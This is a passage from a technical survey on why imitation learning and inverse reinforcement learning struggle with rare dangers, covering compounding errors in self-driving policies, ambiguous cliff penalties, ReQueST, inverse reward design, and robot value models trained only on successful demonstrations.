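We can count errors per trip instead of per step. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a trip is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving. If R is the most reward a trip can earn, the learner loses at most R times that chance compared with the expert. A learner that disagrees with the expert on 1% of trips loses at most 1% of R, however long the trips are.

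This alone doesn't contradict the older bound. An error rate of ε per step can mean a disagreement on up to εT of trips, and if R is T points, the loss is again up to T²ε. What Foster and colleagues add is that the chance of a disagreement can shrink quickly with more data, regardless of T. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most

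8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded trips and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trips and δ = 5%, this comes to 1.4% of R. The older analysis, apart from a constant, would allow a loss of the entire reward on a 600-step trip. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that questions the expert during training can do better across all classes of policies, and that includes DAgger.

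The two conditions that matter most for driving are that the learner uses the same rule at every step, as nearly all real systems do, and that it can represent the expert's policy. The second is doubtful when the expert is a human driver, who may react to a siren that the cameras can't record. If the learner's error rate can never fall below one step in 10,000, for example, the standard bound allows a loss of 6% of R over 600 steps and all of R over 10,000. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that a learner could in principle avoid this growth in error, but that efficient algorithms can remove only part of it.

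In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies lost no more on long runs than on short ones. The experts were neural networks and the learners had the same design, so the second condition held. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, losses grew with length because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

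Like the coverage guarantees for offline reinforcement learning, this one doesn't promise that a car which has already drifted will return to its lane.

### Why steering is harder than choosing words

Unlike a language model, which can output exactly the same word as the expert, a self-driving car never matches the expert's steering angle exactly. Some disagreement is therefore certain on every trip, so Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't help. The outcome depends on whether these tiny differences shrink or grow.

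Suppose a car is one millimetre off its path, and its corrections make the error 5% larger at each step. At ten steps a second, the error reaches 13 centimetres after ten seconds and 17 metres after twenty. If the corrections instead shrink the error by 5% at each step, the total error never exceeds two centimetres, even if the car makes a new one-millimetre mistake at every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning can produce the first kind of behaviour even when the system is naturally stable and the expert is smooth and predictable. If the learned policy is also smooth and predictable, its error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds for every algorithm that produces such a policy from expert data alone,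 including offline reinforcement learning.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recorded data which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a bad imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well must therefore risk making one of the systems unstable. If the system is already unstable, no method that relies only on expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

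This is a worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous movements, yet its imitators did not get worse on longer runs. But when Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system designed to be difficult, ordinary cloning drifted further and further from the right path, and even random actions ended up closer to it.

In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better, because they had fewer chances to react badly to their own errors. The drawback in traffic is that a car at 50 kilometres per hour that commits to eight actions at ten per second travels 11 metres before it can respond to anything new.

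Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reaches a similar result by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to keep correcting. In theory, this removes the need to question the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does. The method resembles Pomerleau's use of shifted images, except that the expert provides real corrections. The noise must be small enough for the expert to drive safely, so the method covers drifting out of lane much better than skidding on ice.

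### Where driving systems get recovery data now

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's PilotNet, which came after ALVINN and steered from camera images, also used shifted and rotated views to teach recovery. Many developers now go further and apply DAgger in a simulator built from real recordings. The model drives and a program supplies the labels, which avoids the danger of real driving and the fatigue of a human expert.

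*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how the company comma.ai uses a simulator to train the steering for its driver-assistance products. The company builds the simulator from human driving, either by shifting recorded images to a new viewpoint or by using a *world model*, a network that generates what the camera would see next.

*Lao Siji* (2026) starts from comma.ai's released model and retrains it partly on its own simulated driving. In some examples, a teacher program supplies a path back for the model to imitate. In others, the model trains without a path, using only a loss that accounts for road edges and other road users. Bansal and colleagues also sometimes switched imitation off. The last round of training changed the *Lao Siji* model's weights by only 3.9%.

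*LaWanle* (2026) lets a policy drive through 719 reconstructed scenes, and a teacher with a map labels the way back to the lane from each state the policy reaches. For extra practice at junctions, the simulator suddenly turns the car by up to 2 degrees or shifts it by up to 0.875 metres there. This produced 9,091 recovery examples, which made up a quarter of each batch in a final round of training. Collecting the data from the policy's own driving took about 28 hours on a graphics processor, compared with Waymo's 60 days of expert driving.

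This kind of training can help a lot. *OPTED* (2026) reports that it raised one model's score on simulated scenes from 26.5% to 41.8% and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%. The training also beat a method that kept the simulated car close to the recorded route, which suggests that models learn more from their own mistakes than from small departures chosen for them. In another comparison, the first model went from one infraction every 140 metres to one every 210, which is still far from safe driving.

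Besides getting back into lane, a self-driving car must recover when it gets too close to other vehicles. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined SimLingo, a driving model trained on fixed expert data, and found that collisions caused roughly 80% of its failed routes. When the model drove, it came much closer to colliding with other vehicles than the experts had in its training data. *TakeAD* (2025) addresses this with a rule-based expert that has access to the position of everything in the simulator and takes over when it detects a collision risk. The model then trains on the expert's actions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in generated scenes and reports substantially fewer collisions and more completed scenarios, again in simulation.

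### Whether simulated dangers match real ones

Before Pomerleau trained ALVINN on real roads, he used 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that differences between these scenes and real images often led to poor driving. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads had trouble with a sharp real bend.

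Scenes reconstructed from recordings look much more realistic, but the other road users in them may still not behave as real ones would. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Of the 40 BC-SAC failures the team examined, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked. Replay can also make a bad manoeuvre look safer than it is, because replayed drivers never panic or swerve in response. *CRAFT* (2026) points out more generally that a simulator can't capture real interaction if its traffic doesn't react.

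The physics also matters. OPTED reports that driving improved significantly when the car's controller respected the limit on how hard tyres can brake and turn at once. Recovering from a skid depends on this limit, so a policy that learned to recover in a simulator with too much grip might fail on a wet road.

World models learn to predict what happens next from recordings, and if careful people did the driving, the recordings contain few crashes. A world model's predictions of what happens after a car leaves the road may therefore be guesses, like a value model's estimate for the bottom of the ravine, and testing in the same simulator wouldn't reveal any mistakes.

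The evidence is better for small corrections. Waymo's final model behaved on a real car as it had in simulation, and comma.ai's products, trained in a simulator, steer real cars. Neither result shows whether a policy can handle a real emergency.

Developers get data on real emergencies when a human takes over from the software. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 such takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with the 30 seconds before and after. More than a third involved navigation and another third lane changes. The human's correction shows how to get out of the situation but not how to avoid it, since the software's mistake came earlier. The developers therefore build alternative paths for the seconds before the takeover, for instance by starting the human's correction sooner, and they use a learned scoring model to determine when one should replace the original target.

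The dangers and road users are real, but a good safety driver takes over before anything goes wrong, so the recording doesn't show whether the software would have crashed or recovered a second later. A cautious driver's unnecessary takeover can therefore look the same as one that saved a life. Unlike the pneumonia records, the log shows when the human intervened. A developer can replay the scene from that moment without the driver, but only in a simulator, where the result depends on how the simulated traffic reacts.

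## Inferring how bad a danger is from people who avoid it

When a safety driver takes over from the software, we learn that something looked dangerous, but not how dangerous it was. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goals from their behaviour, has the same difficulty. A machine that pursues those goals in places the expert never went needs to know how bad each danger is. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) identifies the main obstacle as the fact that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

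Some of these functions are trivial. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so this reward fits anything an expert does. Others are harmless, such as the true reward with every number doubled. The problem here comes from the third kind listed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where two meaningfully different rewards can both make the observed behaviour optimal.

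### A small grid with a cliff

Suppose a robot has to cross this grid, moving one square at a time.

| Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Edge | Edge | Ground |
| Start | Cliff | Cliff | Goal |

Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling off the cliff ends the trip. The route along the edge takes five moves and yields 5 points, while the route along the top row takes seven moves and yields 3.

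If every move works as intended, an expert takes the edge route and never falls. This behaviour fits a penalty of 10 or 10,000 for falling. It also fits no penalty at all, because a fall means missing the goal. It would even fit a prize of 5 points for falling, since stepping straight off the cliff would then be worth 4 points, one less than walking to the goal.

Now add wind that has a 2% chance of blowing the robot off each edge square. The edge route carries about a 4% risk of a fall, which costs the penalty plus the 10 points for the goal. The top row costs 2 extra points, so it is the better route if

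0.04 × (penalty + 10) > 2

or, roughly, if the penalty is above 40. An expert who takes the top row has therefore shown that the penalty is more than about 40, but 50 and 10,000 still fit equally well. A million more trips would not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that several rewards typically remain consistent with the data even in the limit of infinite data.

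The difference between the penalties matters once the robot uses the reward somewhere else. Suppose the only safe detour on another grid takes 20 extra moves. With a penalty of 50, the risk on the edge lowers the robot's expected score by 2.4 points, so it walks along the edge. With a penalty of 10,000, the risk lowers the score by about 400 points, and the robot should take the detour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which differences between rewards cannot be determined from various kinds of data, and which of those differences affect later uses. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person's general preferences, such as avoiding cliffs, that apply on top of whatever task a robot has. It proves that the only error in these preferences that is harmless in every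 possible task is adding the same constant to the reward for every state.

Watching the expert in different conditions narrows the range of possible penalties. If the expert still takes the top row when the wind has only a 0.1% chance of blowing the robot off each edge square, the penalty must be above about 990. If the expert walks along the edge when the chance is 0.01%, the penalty must be below about 9,990. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove more generally that, for experts whose choices are slightly random, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, can resolve the ambiguity. However, the upper limit in the example comes from seeing the expert accept some risk, so an expert who always keeps away from the edge provides no upper limit.

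### Ten thousand runs without an accident

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li describe a worse failure, in which the learned reward left out the danger. An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe cells, and at each step has a 20% chance of moving at random. The algorithm received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. It learned a high reward for the goal but rated the unsafe cells much like their neighbours. The policy learned from the demonstrations had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's policy.

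Those figures also show that the demonstrations were not a fair sample of the expert's behaviour. With a 24.6% chance per run, about 2,460 of 10,000 ordinary runs would have entered the unsafe area. The algorithm could have learned from the missing accidents where things go wrong, though not how much those accidents matter.

In Zhou and Li's remedy, a person first marks the unsafe states and sets a limit on the chance of entering them. A program called a *model checker* calculates that chance for each policy the algorithm proposes. If the chance exceeds the limit, another program produces a *counterexample*, a set of paths into the unsafe area whose combined probability is above the limit. The algorithm then looks for a reward that favours both resembling the expert and avoiding the counterexamples. With a limit of 20%, the resulting policy had a 19.0% chance of entering the unsafe area,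 lower than the expert's. With a limit of 5%, the chance was 4.2%.

Another test of the method used a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The cart is in an unsafe state if it is too far to one side while the pole leans steeply the same way. All 2,000 demonstrations lasted the full 200 steps without entering an unsafe state.

| Policy | Chance of entering an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
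|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, so it never has to move the cart far. The table shows how much performance is lost for more safety, but choosing a row requires knowing how bad a violation is, and the person who sets the limit has to judge that. The method also requires a model of how the agent moves and someone who already knows where the danger is.

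### Carefulness as a measure of danger

People often reveal how bad a danger is by how much trouble they take to avoid it. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, give the example of a robot operator who might slow the robot down when a person is nearby. Young animals learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's fearful reaction, without ever seeing an attack. Hanslope and Aitchison wanted to use the same kind of evidence in inverse reinforcement learning to distinguish catastrophes from merely undesirable events.

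The test world is a grid of 4 by 6 squares with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. For every move, the player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise in a random direction. That probability is 50% at level 1, about 97% at level 5, and about 99.9% at level 10. The player loses points in proportion to c.

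A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each level of care costs 1 point and a quarter of the failed moves next to the cliff end in a fall. Raising care from level c − 1 to level c cuts the chance of a failed move by 2^(−c), so it is worth paying for if

2^(−c) × (loss from a fall) / 4 > 1

A player who stops at level 3 therefore treats a fall as a loss of between 32 and 64 points, and one who stops at level 10 treats it as a loss of between 4,096 and 8,192. Each extra level doubles the implied loss, which can be inferred even if the player never falls. In the wind example, the expert chose once between two routes, which gave only one limit. Here every step next to the cliff gives both a lower and an upper limit, unless the player is already at the highest level, where it gives only a lower one.

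Hanslope and Aitchison first ran a method that doesn't take the expert's carefulness into account. It assumes the expert picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is a constant, so even very bad actions have a small chance of being picked. With unlimited data, this method would find the correct reward. With 10,000 computer-generated runs, or *rollouts*, it detected the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

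The formula suggests why. If β is 1, the expert picks an action worth 10 points less than the best one about once for every 22,000 times they pick the best. They would practically never pick one worth 100 or 10,000 points less, so we couldn't distinguish those two values from any realistic amount of data.

When carefulness was recorded, 100 rollouts by a computer player were enough to infer how severe a fall was. Ten games played by a person, who held down a key for longer to take more care, were also enough. Because the person didn't always make the best move, Hanslope and Aitchison used a more tolerant method that penalises a candidate reward when it makes the player's choices look poor. The rewards inferred from the human games varied considerably, which they attributed to having only ten games.

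The comparison of 10,000 rollouts with 100 or ten exaggerates the benefit of carefulness, because the baseline also used a different algorithm and its moves always went in the chosen direction. The method for the computer player selected the reward that made the expert's choices better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with rewards capped at 1,000. This tends to push penalties towards the cap, so some of the severity may have come from the cap rather than the player's care.

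There are larger doubts about using the idea outside a toy world. The only human player was one of the two researchers, who knew how the game worked and what the experiment was for. The game also recorded carefulness directly and showed on screen what the player gave up for it. For real tasks, Hanslope and Aitchison suggest estimating carefulness from the speed of a person's actions. But people also slow down because they are tired, unsure of the way or carrying something that spills, and a model would have to separate these reasons from fear of a catastrophe. Even then, carefulness reveals only what the person believes, so an operator who doesn't know about a danger takes no care over it.

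### Asking people about imagined situations

Instead of inferring how people feel about danger, a program can ask them. Reddy and colleagues call their method for doing this ReQueST. It has four steps:

1. Record behaviour in the training environment, and fit a *generative model* to it. This model can produce plausible starting situations and predict what each action will lead to.
2. Use the model to compose short imagined episodes, and ask a user to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral.
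3. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, then return to step 2 until the user is satisfied.
4. Deploy an agent that uses the generative model to plan ahead and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The predicted reward is an average of the three labels' values, weighted by the probability the networks assign to each label. In one task, a good state earned 1 point, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks together give a state a 20% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being neutral, its reward is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Reddy and colleagues chose the −10 themselves, and in a racing game they used −1 for unsafe states and 10 for good ones. ReQueST therefore learns which states are unsafe, but a designer still has to decide how bad they are.

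The program composes four kinds of episode, because each can expose a different fault in the reward model:

- Episodes on which the networks disagree most show where a label would change the model.
- Episodes with the highest predicted reward reveal places that the model wrongly thinks are good.
- Episodes with the lowest predicted reward add examples of danger, which ordinary behaviour rarely supplies.
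- Episodes unlike any the user has labelled cover gaps that the networks may not register as uncertain.

The last kind is useful because networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, as Fujimoto and colleagues found with value models. Another setting controls how realistic the episodes must be. Unrealistic episodes can cover rarer situations, but a user may not be able to tell what they show.

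The clearest results come from a task in which an agent moves around a square containing a goal and a trap. In training the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in testing it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods limited to questions about places the agent had reached in training. Those methods identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

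The first demonstrations went up and to the right from the start to the goal, so the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be even better. ReQueST's first high-reward questions were about the far upper right corner, and the user corrected the model by labelling that corner neutral. In the racing game, the most helpful episodes were the low-reward ones, which showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible.

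These tests were run under ideal conditions, with programs that knew the true rewards acting as the users. In the task with the trap and another on recognising handwritten digits, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse, when the test situations matched the training ones, because questions about real situations were then more useful. In the racing game, ReQueST did better even though the starting situations also matched, mostly because the other methods' questions lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road.

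### From a flat square to a three-dimensional world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a first-person view. On a platform with no walls, the agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring this world while trying not to fall off. A network learned from their 15,000 recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.

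Labelling took only ten more hours. A contractor drew a curve for each of 700 short generated clips, showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The other 200 showed what the reward model rated best or worst after training on the first 500.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained in the world itself ate all three, but it fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls. Nearly all of those were mistakes by the contractors, and Rahtz and colleagues think that paying people to be more careful could prevent most of them.

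They then tested whether the system needed those accidental falls by deleting every recording that contained one, training a new prediction network and collecting new curves. The agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because the contractors had been told to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to give low scores near the edge from clips in which nobody fell.

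This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn to avoid a disaster missing from its data. But the data did include the approach to the disaster, because the contractors had instructions to go everywhere, including the edges, and not just to collect apples. A record of skilled people at work would have much poorer coverage. The scores also didn't reflect severity, since going near the edge and falling off it both got the minimum.

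### When the generator leaves out the danger

ReQueST's questions can cover only situations that its generative model can produce. In two of the original experiments, Reddy and colleagues made sure that the model could produce the situations missing from the training data. For the square with the trap, they wrote the rules of movement into the program and allowed questions about a jump from the starting point to any position, including inside the trap. They say the method should fail on this task if its questions must be realistic. In the handwritten-digit task, training covered only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the generative model had learned from all ten.

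Without such help, a model that had learned only from the cliff driver's log might show the car crossing the edge and rolling on over level ground. A user judging only what the clip showed would label it neutral. The reward model would then learn from a human label that driving off the cliff is fine. This is worse than having no label, because the networks would no longer disagree about it. A user who knew the road might object, but only if the clip still looked like that road.

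Rahtz and colleagues saw milder versions of this. Their network's predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours, and they instructed contractors to score a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow. An unfamiliar danger would therefore count as neutral if the network rendered it as a blur. The network could also show dangers where there were none. In a second world, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. If the blocks weren't visible at the start, the network placed them arbitrarily, so the researchers always started the agent facing them.

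Recordings of safe behaviour contain no warning of some dangers. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Nothing is wrong until the grip opens and the cup breaks. They suggest training the prediction network on similar accidents that do little harm, such as dropping plastic cups. They also think a robot might not need to understand the danger if it stays close enough to rewarded behaviour, as with the survival instinct in offline reinforcement learning. This wouldn't work in the world with the red blocks, because the blocks stand between the agent and the apples.

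A person who knows what should happen can search for such errors by steering through the generated world, for example by walking backwards off the platform. Rahtz and colleagues hoped that running the agent in the generated world would eventually show whether it was safe to deploy, but their network wasn't accurate enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings by how well the agent did in the "real" environment, and they acknowledge that this isn't an option for a real task.

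### Planning for the worst reward that fits

When the evidence fits several rewards, a more cautious approach is to choose the behaviour with the best worst-case result across all of them. This is similar to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty is about what the designer wants rather than what will happen.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines a reward as fitting if the expert's behaviour comes within some margin ε of the best possible score under it. Its example has two routes and two possible rewards, and the expert took the top route.

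| | First reward | Second reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If ε is 25, both rewards fit the expert's behavior, because the expert lost only 20 points even under the second. An imitator would take the top route, but Huang and colleagues' method takes the bottom one, which guarantees 90 points.

Real problems have far too many possible rewards to list, so the practical algorithm runs a repeated game. In each round, one side finds a good policy for the rewards chosen so far, and the other finds a reward that fits the data but under which the policies so far do badly. The final policy picks at random among the policies from all T rounds, and its shortfall from the best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

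One test used a map with five types of terrain and an expert who had seen only four. The expert's behavior gave no information about the fifth, so the worst reward consistent with that behavior made the fifth as bad as possible, and the agent avoided it completely. When moves could go wrong at random, the agent also left more space around the unknown terrain.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same caution to a reward function that a designer has written by hand. Their designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass, and forgets that the world might contain lava. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places where the designer expected to use it. They use Bayes' rule to estimate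 how probable each possible true reward is:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each type of terrain, and φ records how much of each type the robot crosses in the training world when it follows the written reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other behaviour would have scored. The training world has no lava, so the weight on lava affects the formula only through P(w), the assumption made in advance. Harmless lava and deadly lava therefore remain as probable as they were before.

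The robot then draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst case. Suppose the sampled weights on lava are −5, 0 and +3, and crossing one lava square would save 2 points. On average the crossing is worth about 1.3 points, so a robot that planned for the average would drive across. In the worst case crossing loses 3 points, so the robot goes around.

This approach reliably kept the robot off the lava in the simplest tests, where the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain. It worked almost as well when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did much worse when the designer defined the reward using the labels of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to interpret behaviour planned on those labels, which have no simple relation to the sensor readings. That made it harder to infer what the designer wanted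 and how uncertain to be about it.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Both methods assume the worst penalty allowed instead of estimating the true one, and somebody has to choose that limit. Huang and colleagues limit every weight to between −1 and 1, so unknown terrain counts as −1 whether it is lava or carpet. In the windy grid, a robot that assumed a penalty of 10,000 would accept a detour of up to 400 extra moves to avoid a 4% risk of falling. If the true penalty were 50, any detour of more than two extra moves would be wasteful. If the designer had instead set the limit at 50 and the true penalty were 10,000, the robot would take risks it shouldn't.

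Worst-case planning also keeps a robot away from good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if the designer had mentioned neither. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the alternative of preferring actions whose reward varies little across the sampled possibilities. That would rule out the gold too, because its value is just as uncertain.

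Huang and colleagues show that more evidence can reduce this caution. They placed a blue block on one side of a pole-balancing cart and a yellow block on the other, without telling the agent what either did. One expert had practised with only the blue block and kept away from it. An agent that learned from this expert avoided both blocks and stayed in the narrow strip between them. When the agent also learned from a second expert, who had moved freely past the yellow block, it used that side of the track too.

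The second expert went near the unknown thing without harm, an example that the first expert's careful behaviour could not provide. Where no such expert exists, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea. The designer could answer a question about lava in a few seconds, but the robot must first recognise that it is unsure about the terrain.

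## Robot reward and value models trained on successes

A robot arm that clears tables has to notice when something goes wrong, such as a cup slipping from its grip. Its training data mostly show people using the arm to do the job well. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the large public robot datasets as heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations. Developers still train value and reward models on these datasets, partly because a successful demonstration needs no labelling, since it starts with nothing done and ends with the job finished.

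### Scoring frames by the time left

Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, treat the last frame of every demonstration as a success. That frame gets a reward of 0 and every earlier frame gets −1. Without discounting, the value of frame t in a demonstration that ends at frame T is therefore minus the number of steps left:

V(s_t) = −(T − t)

In a 100-frame video of someone lifting a cup, frame 60 has a value of −40. Many newer models instead predict *progress*, the fraction t/T, which here is 0.6.

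Both labels depend only on a frame's place in the video, so a model can predict them well from elapsed time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, encountered this problem with a reward model that takes a video and a written instruction. When they gave the model the position of every frame, its scores followed the passage of time more closely in successful videos of new tasks (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts less accurately (0.71 instead of 0.82). They therefore marked the position of the first frame only.

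A model can also rely on the arm's position. In every successful lift, a raised gripper holds an object, so the model may mistake a raised but empty gripper for the end of a successful lift. Du and colleagues withheld the arm's position readings from their value model to make it use the camera images. This makes the shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out, since the images also contain clues about the arm's height.

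Even without shortcuts, the model estimates how long the demonstrator would need to finish. Du and colleagues assume that this estimate is also roughly right for a robot trained to imitate the demonstrator. It will be too optimistic in a state that a person could recover from but the robot could not, such as holding a cup by its rim.

### Lowering the value of nearby states

An early attempt to correct such models came from Luo and colleagues in 2019. They turned their guess that states near the expert's path are worse than the path itself into a formula:

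V(s) = V^E(s*) − λ × ‖s − s*‖

Here s* is the demonstrated state nearest to s, and λ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. During training, the program shifts a demonstrated state slightly at random to make a *negative sample*. It then trains the model to give this sample the original state's value minus λ times the size of the shift. For example, if the original state is 20 steps from the goal and λ is 50 per metre, a state two centimetres to the side should get a value of −21 instead of −20.

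The robot chooses among small random variations on the action a cloned policy would take. A second network predicts the state each variation would lead to, and the robot picks the action whose predicted state has the highest value. Since values decrease with distance from the demonstrated path, this tends to bring the robot back to it. Luo and colleagues lowered the values of unfamiliar states but not of unfamiliar actions, because the action that corrects a mistake may be one the expert never needed.

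They tested the method on simulated robot arms, using only successful demonstrations. On the easiest task, reaching for a point, cloning already succeeded almost every time. The table shows success rates on two harder tasks.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | Value model, no negative samples | Value model with negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, 100 | 66.8% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
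| Pick and place, 200 | 82.0% | 71.6% | 84.0% |
| Push, 100 | 37.3% | 29.3% | 44.0% |
| Push, 200 | 51.3% | 38.7% | 55.2% |

Following the value model trained without negative samples was worse than using no value model. Adding negative samples made following it better than cloning, though the advantage was smaller when there were more demonstrations.

Distance predicts danger poorly when a small change matters much more in one direction than in another. If the robot is carrying a cup near the edge of a table, the formula deducts as much for moving two centimetres towards the middle as for moving two centimetres over the edge. A higher λ would lower both values equally. The formula also penalises harmless states that the expert had no reason to visit, such as the other side of a bowl.

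Distance is even less meaningful for camera images. Adding random noise to a picture of a cup makes the picture grainy but doesn't show the cup broken. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their random shifts may not make sense for images, and suggest shifting a learned summary of the image instead.

### Retrying when the value stops rising

Du and colleagues added no negative samples, yet they used a value model trained on demonstrations to detect failures. Their robot checks whether the estimated time left is falling as fast as it should. It abandons an attempt if

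V(s_{t−k}) > V(s_t) − k

by a clear enough margin. They set k to 20 steps, which is one second for their robot. If the model estimated 60 steps left a second ago, it should now estimate about 40. An estimate of 55 means that the robot gained only five steps in the time it should have gained 20. To avoid false alarms, the robot gives up only if its progress is still too slow after adding two standard deviations for the model's uncertainty.

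The robot then withdraws its arm and tries again. It samples several possible movements from its policy and picks the one that stays furthest from the places where earlier attempts failed.

This can work despite the gap in the data because the model doesn't need an accurate value for the failed state. The state one second earlier usually still resembled the demonstrations, so its estimate is fairly reliable. The failure would go undetected only if the current estimate were too high by about as much as the true value had dropped. Du and colleagues found that unfamiliar mistakes caused abrupt, easily detected changes in the estimate. Another likely reason is that a failed grasp often leaves an object on the table and an empty gripper above it, much like the start of a demonstration. The model has seen many such frames, all labelled as far from finished.

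For one simulated task, the team trained on 3,600 demonstrations and rejected any with slow or fumbled grasps. The method still raised success rates by an average of more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real arm, where each result came from 20 trials. With objects chosen to be hard to grasp, the simulated robot needed an average of 246 steps without retries, 232 with retries at fixed intervals, and 177 when the value model determined their timing.

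The method is not a reliable way to prevent accidents. If the model happens to give an unfamiliar state a high value, the robot will carry on. A robot can also make perfect progress on its task while doing something dangerous, such as carrying a pan of hot oil over a child's head. The alarm often comes after the mistake. In one test it went off a few frames after a plastic lime slipped from the gripper, which was soon enough to pick up the lime but would have been too late to save a wine glass. But sometimes the robot stopped before lifting an object it had gripped badly.

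Retrying also requires a safe way to back out. Lifting the arm is enough for most grasping tasks, but Du and colleagues note that recovery may be much harder in more complicated ones.

### Failures made from successful videos

Zhang and colleagues made artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. Their program plays a video of T frames up to a random frame i and then rewinds it by k frames, so the progress label rises to i/T and then falls to (i − k)/T. In a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, stopping at frame 60 and rewinding to frame 40 makes the robot appear to grasp the cup and then lose it, while the label falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The program also pairs videos with instructions for other tasks and labels these pairs as zero progress.

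On attempts by simulated robots learning 17 new tasks, rewinding raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and how successful the attempts were from 0.56 to 0.82. This difference did not show up on the demonstrations used for training, where the model's scores followed the order of the frames perfectly with or without rewinding. When a real two-armed robot practised for about an hour with the model's rewards, its average success rate on five tasks rose from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and signal each success.

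But every frame of a rewound video comes from a video of a success, so rewinding changes the order of events without adding new states. In a rewound video, a cup may return to where it stood, but it never lands on its side, spills or rolls off the table.

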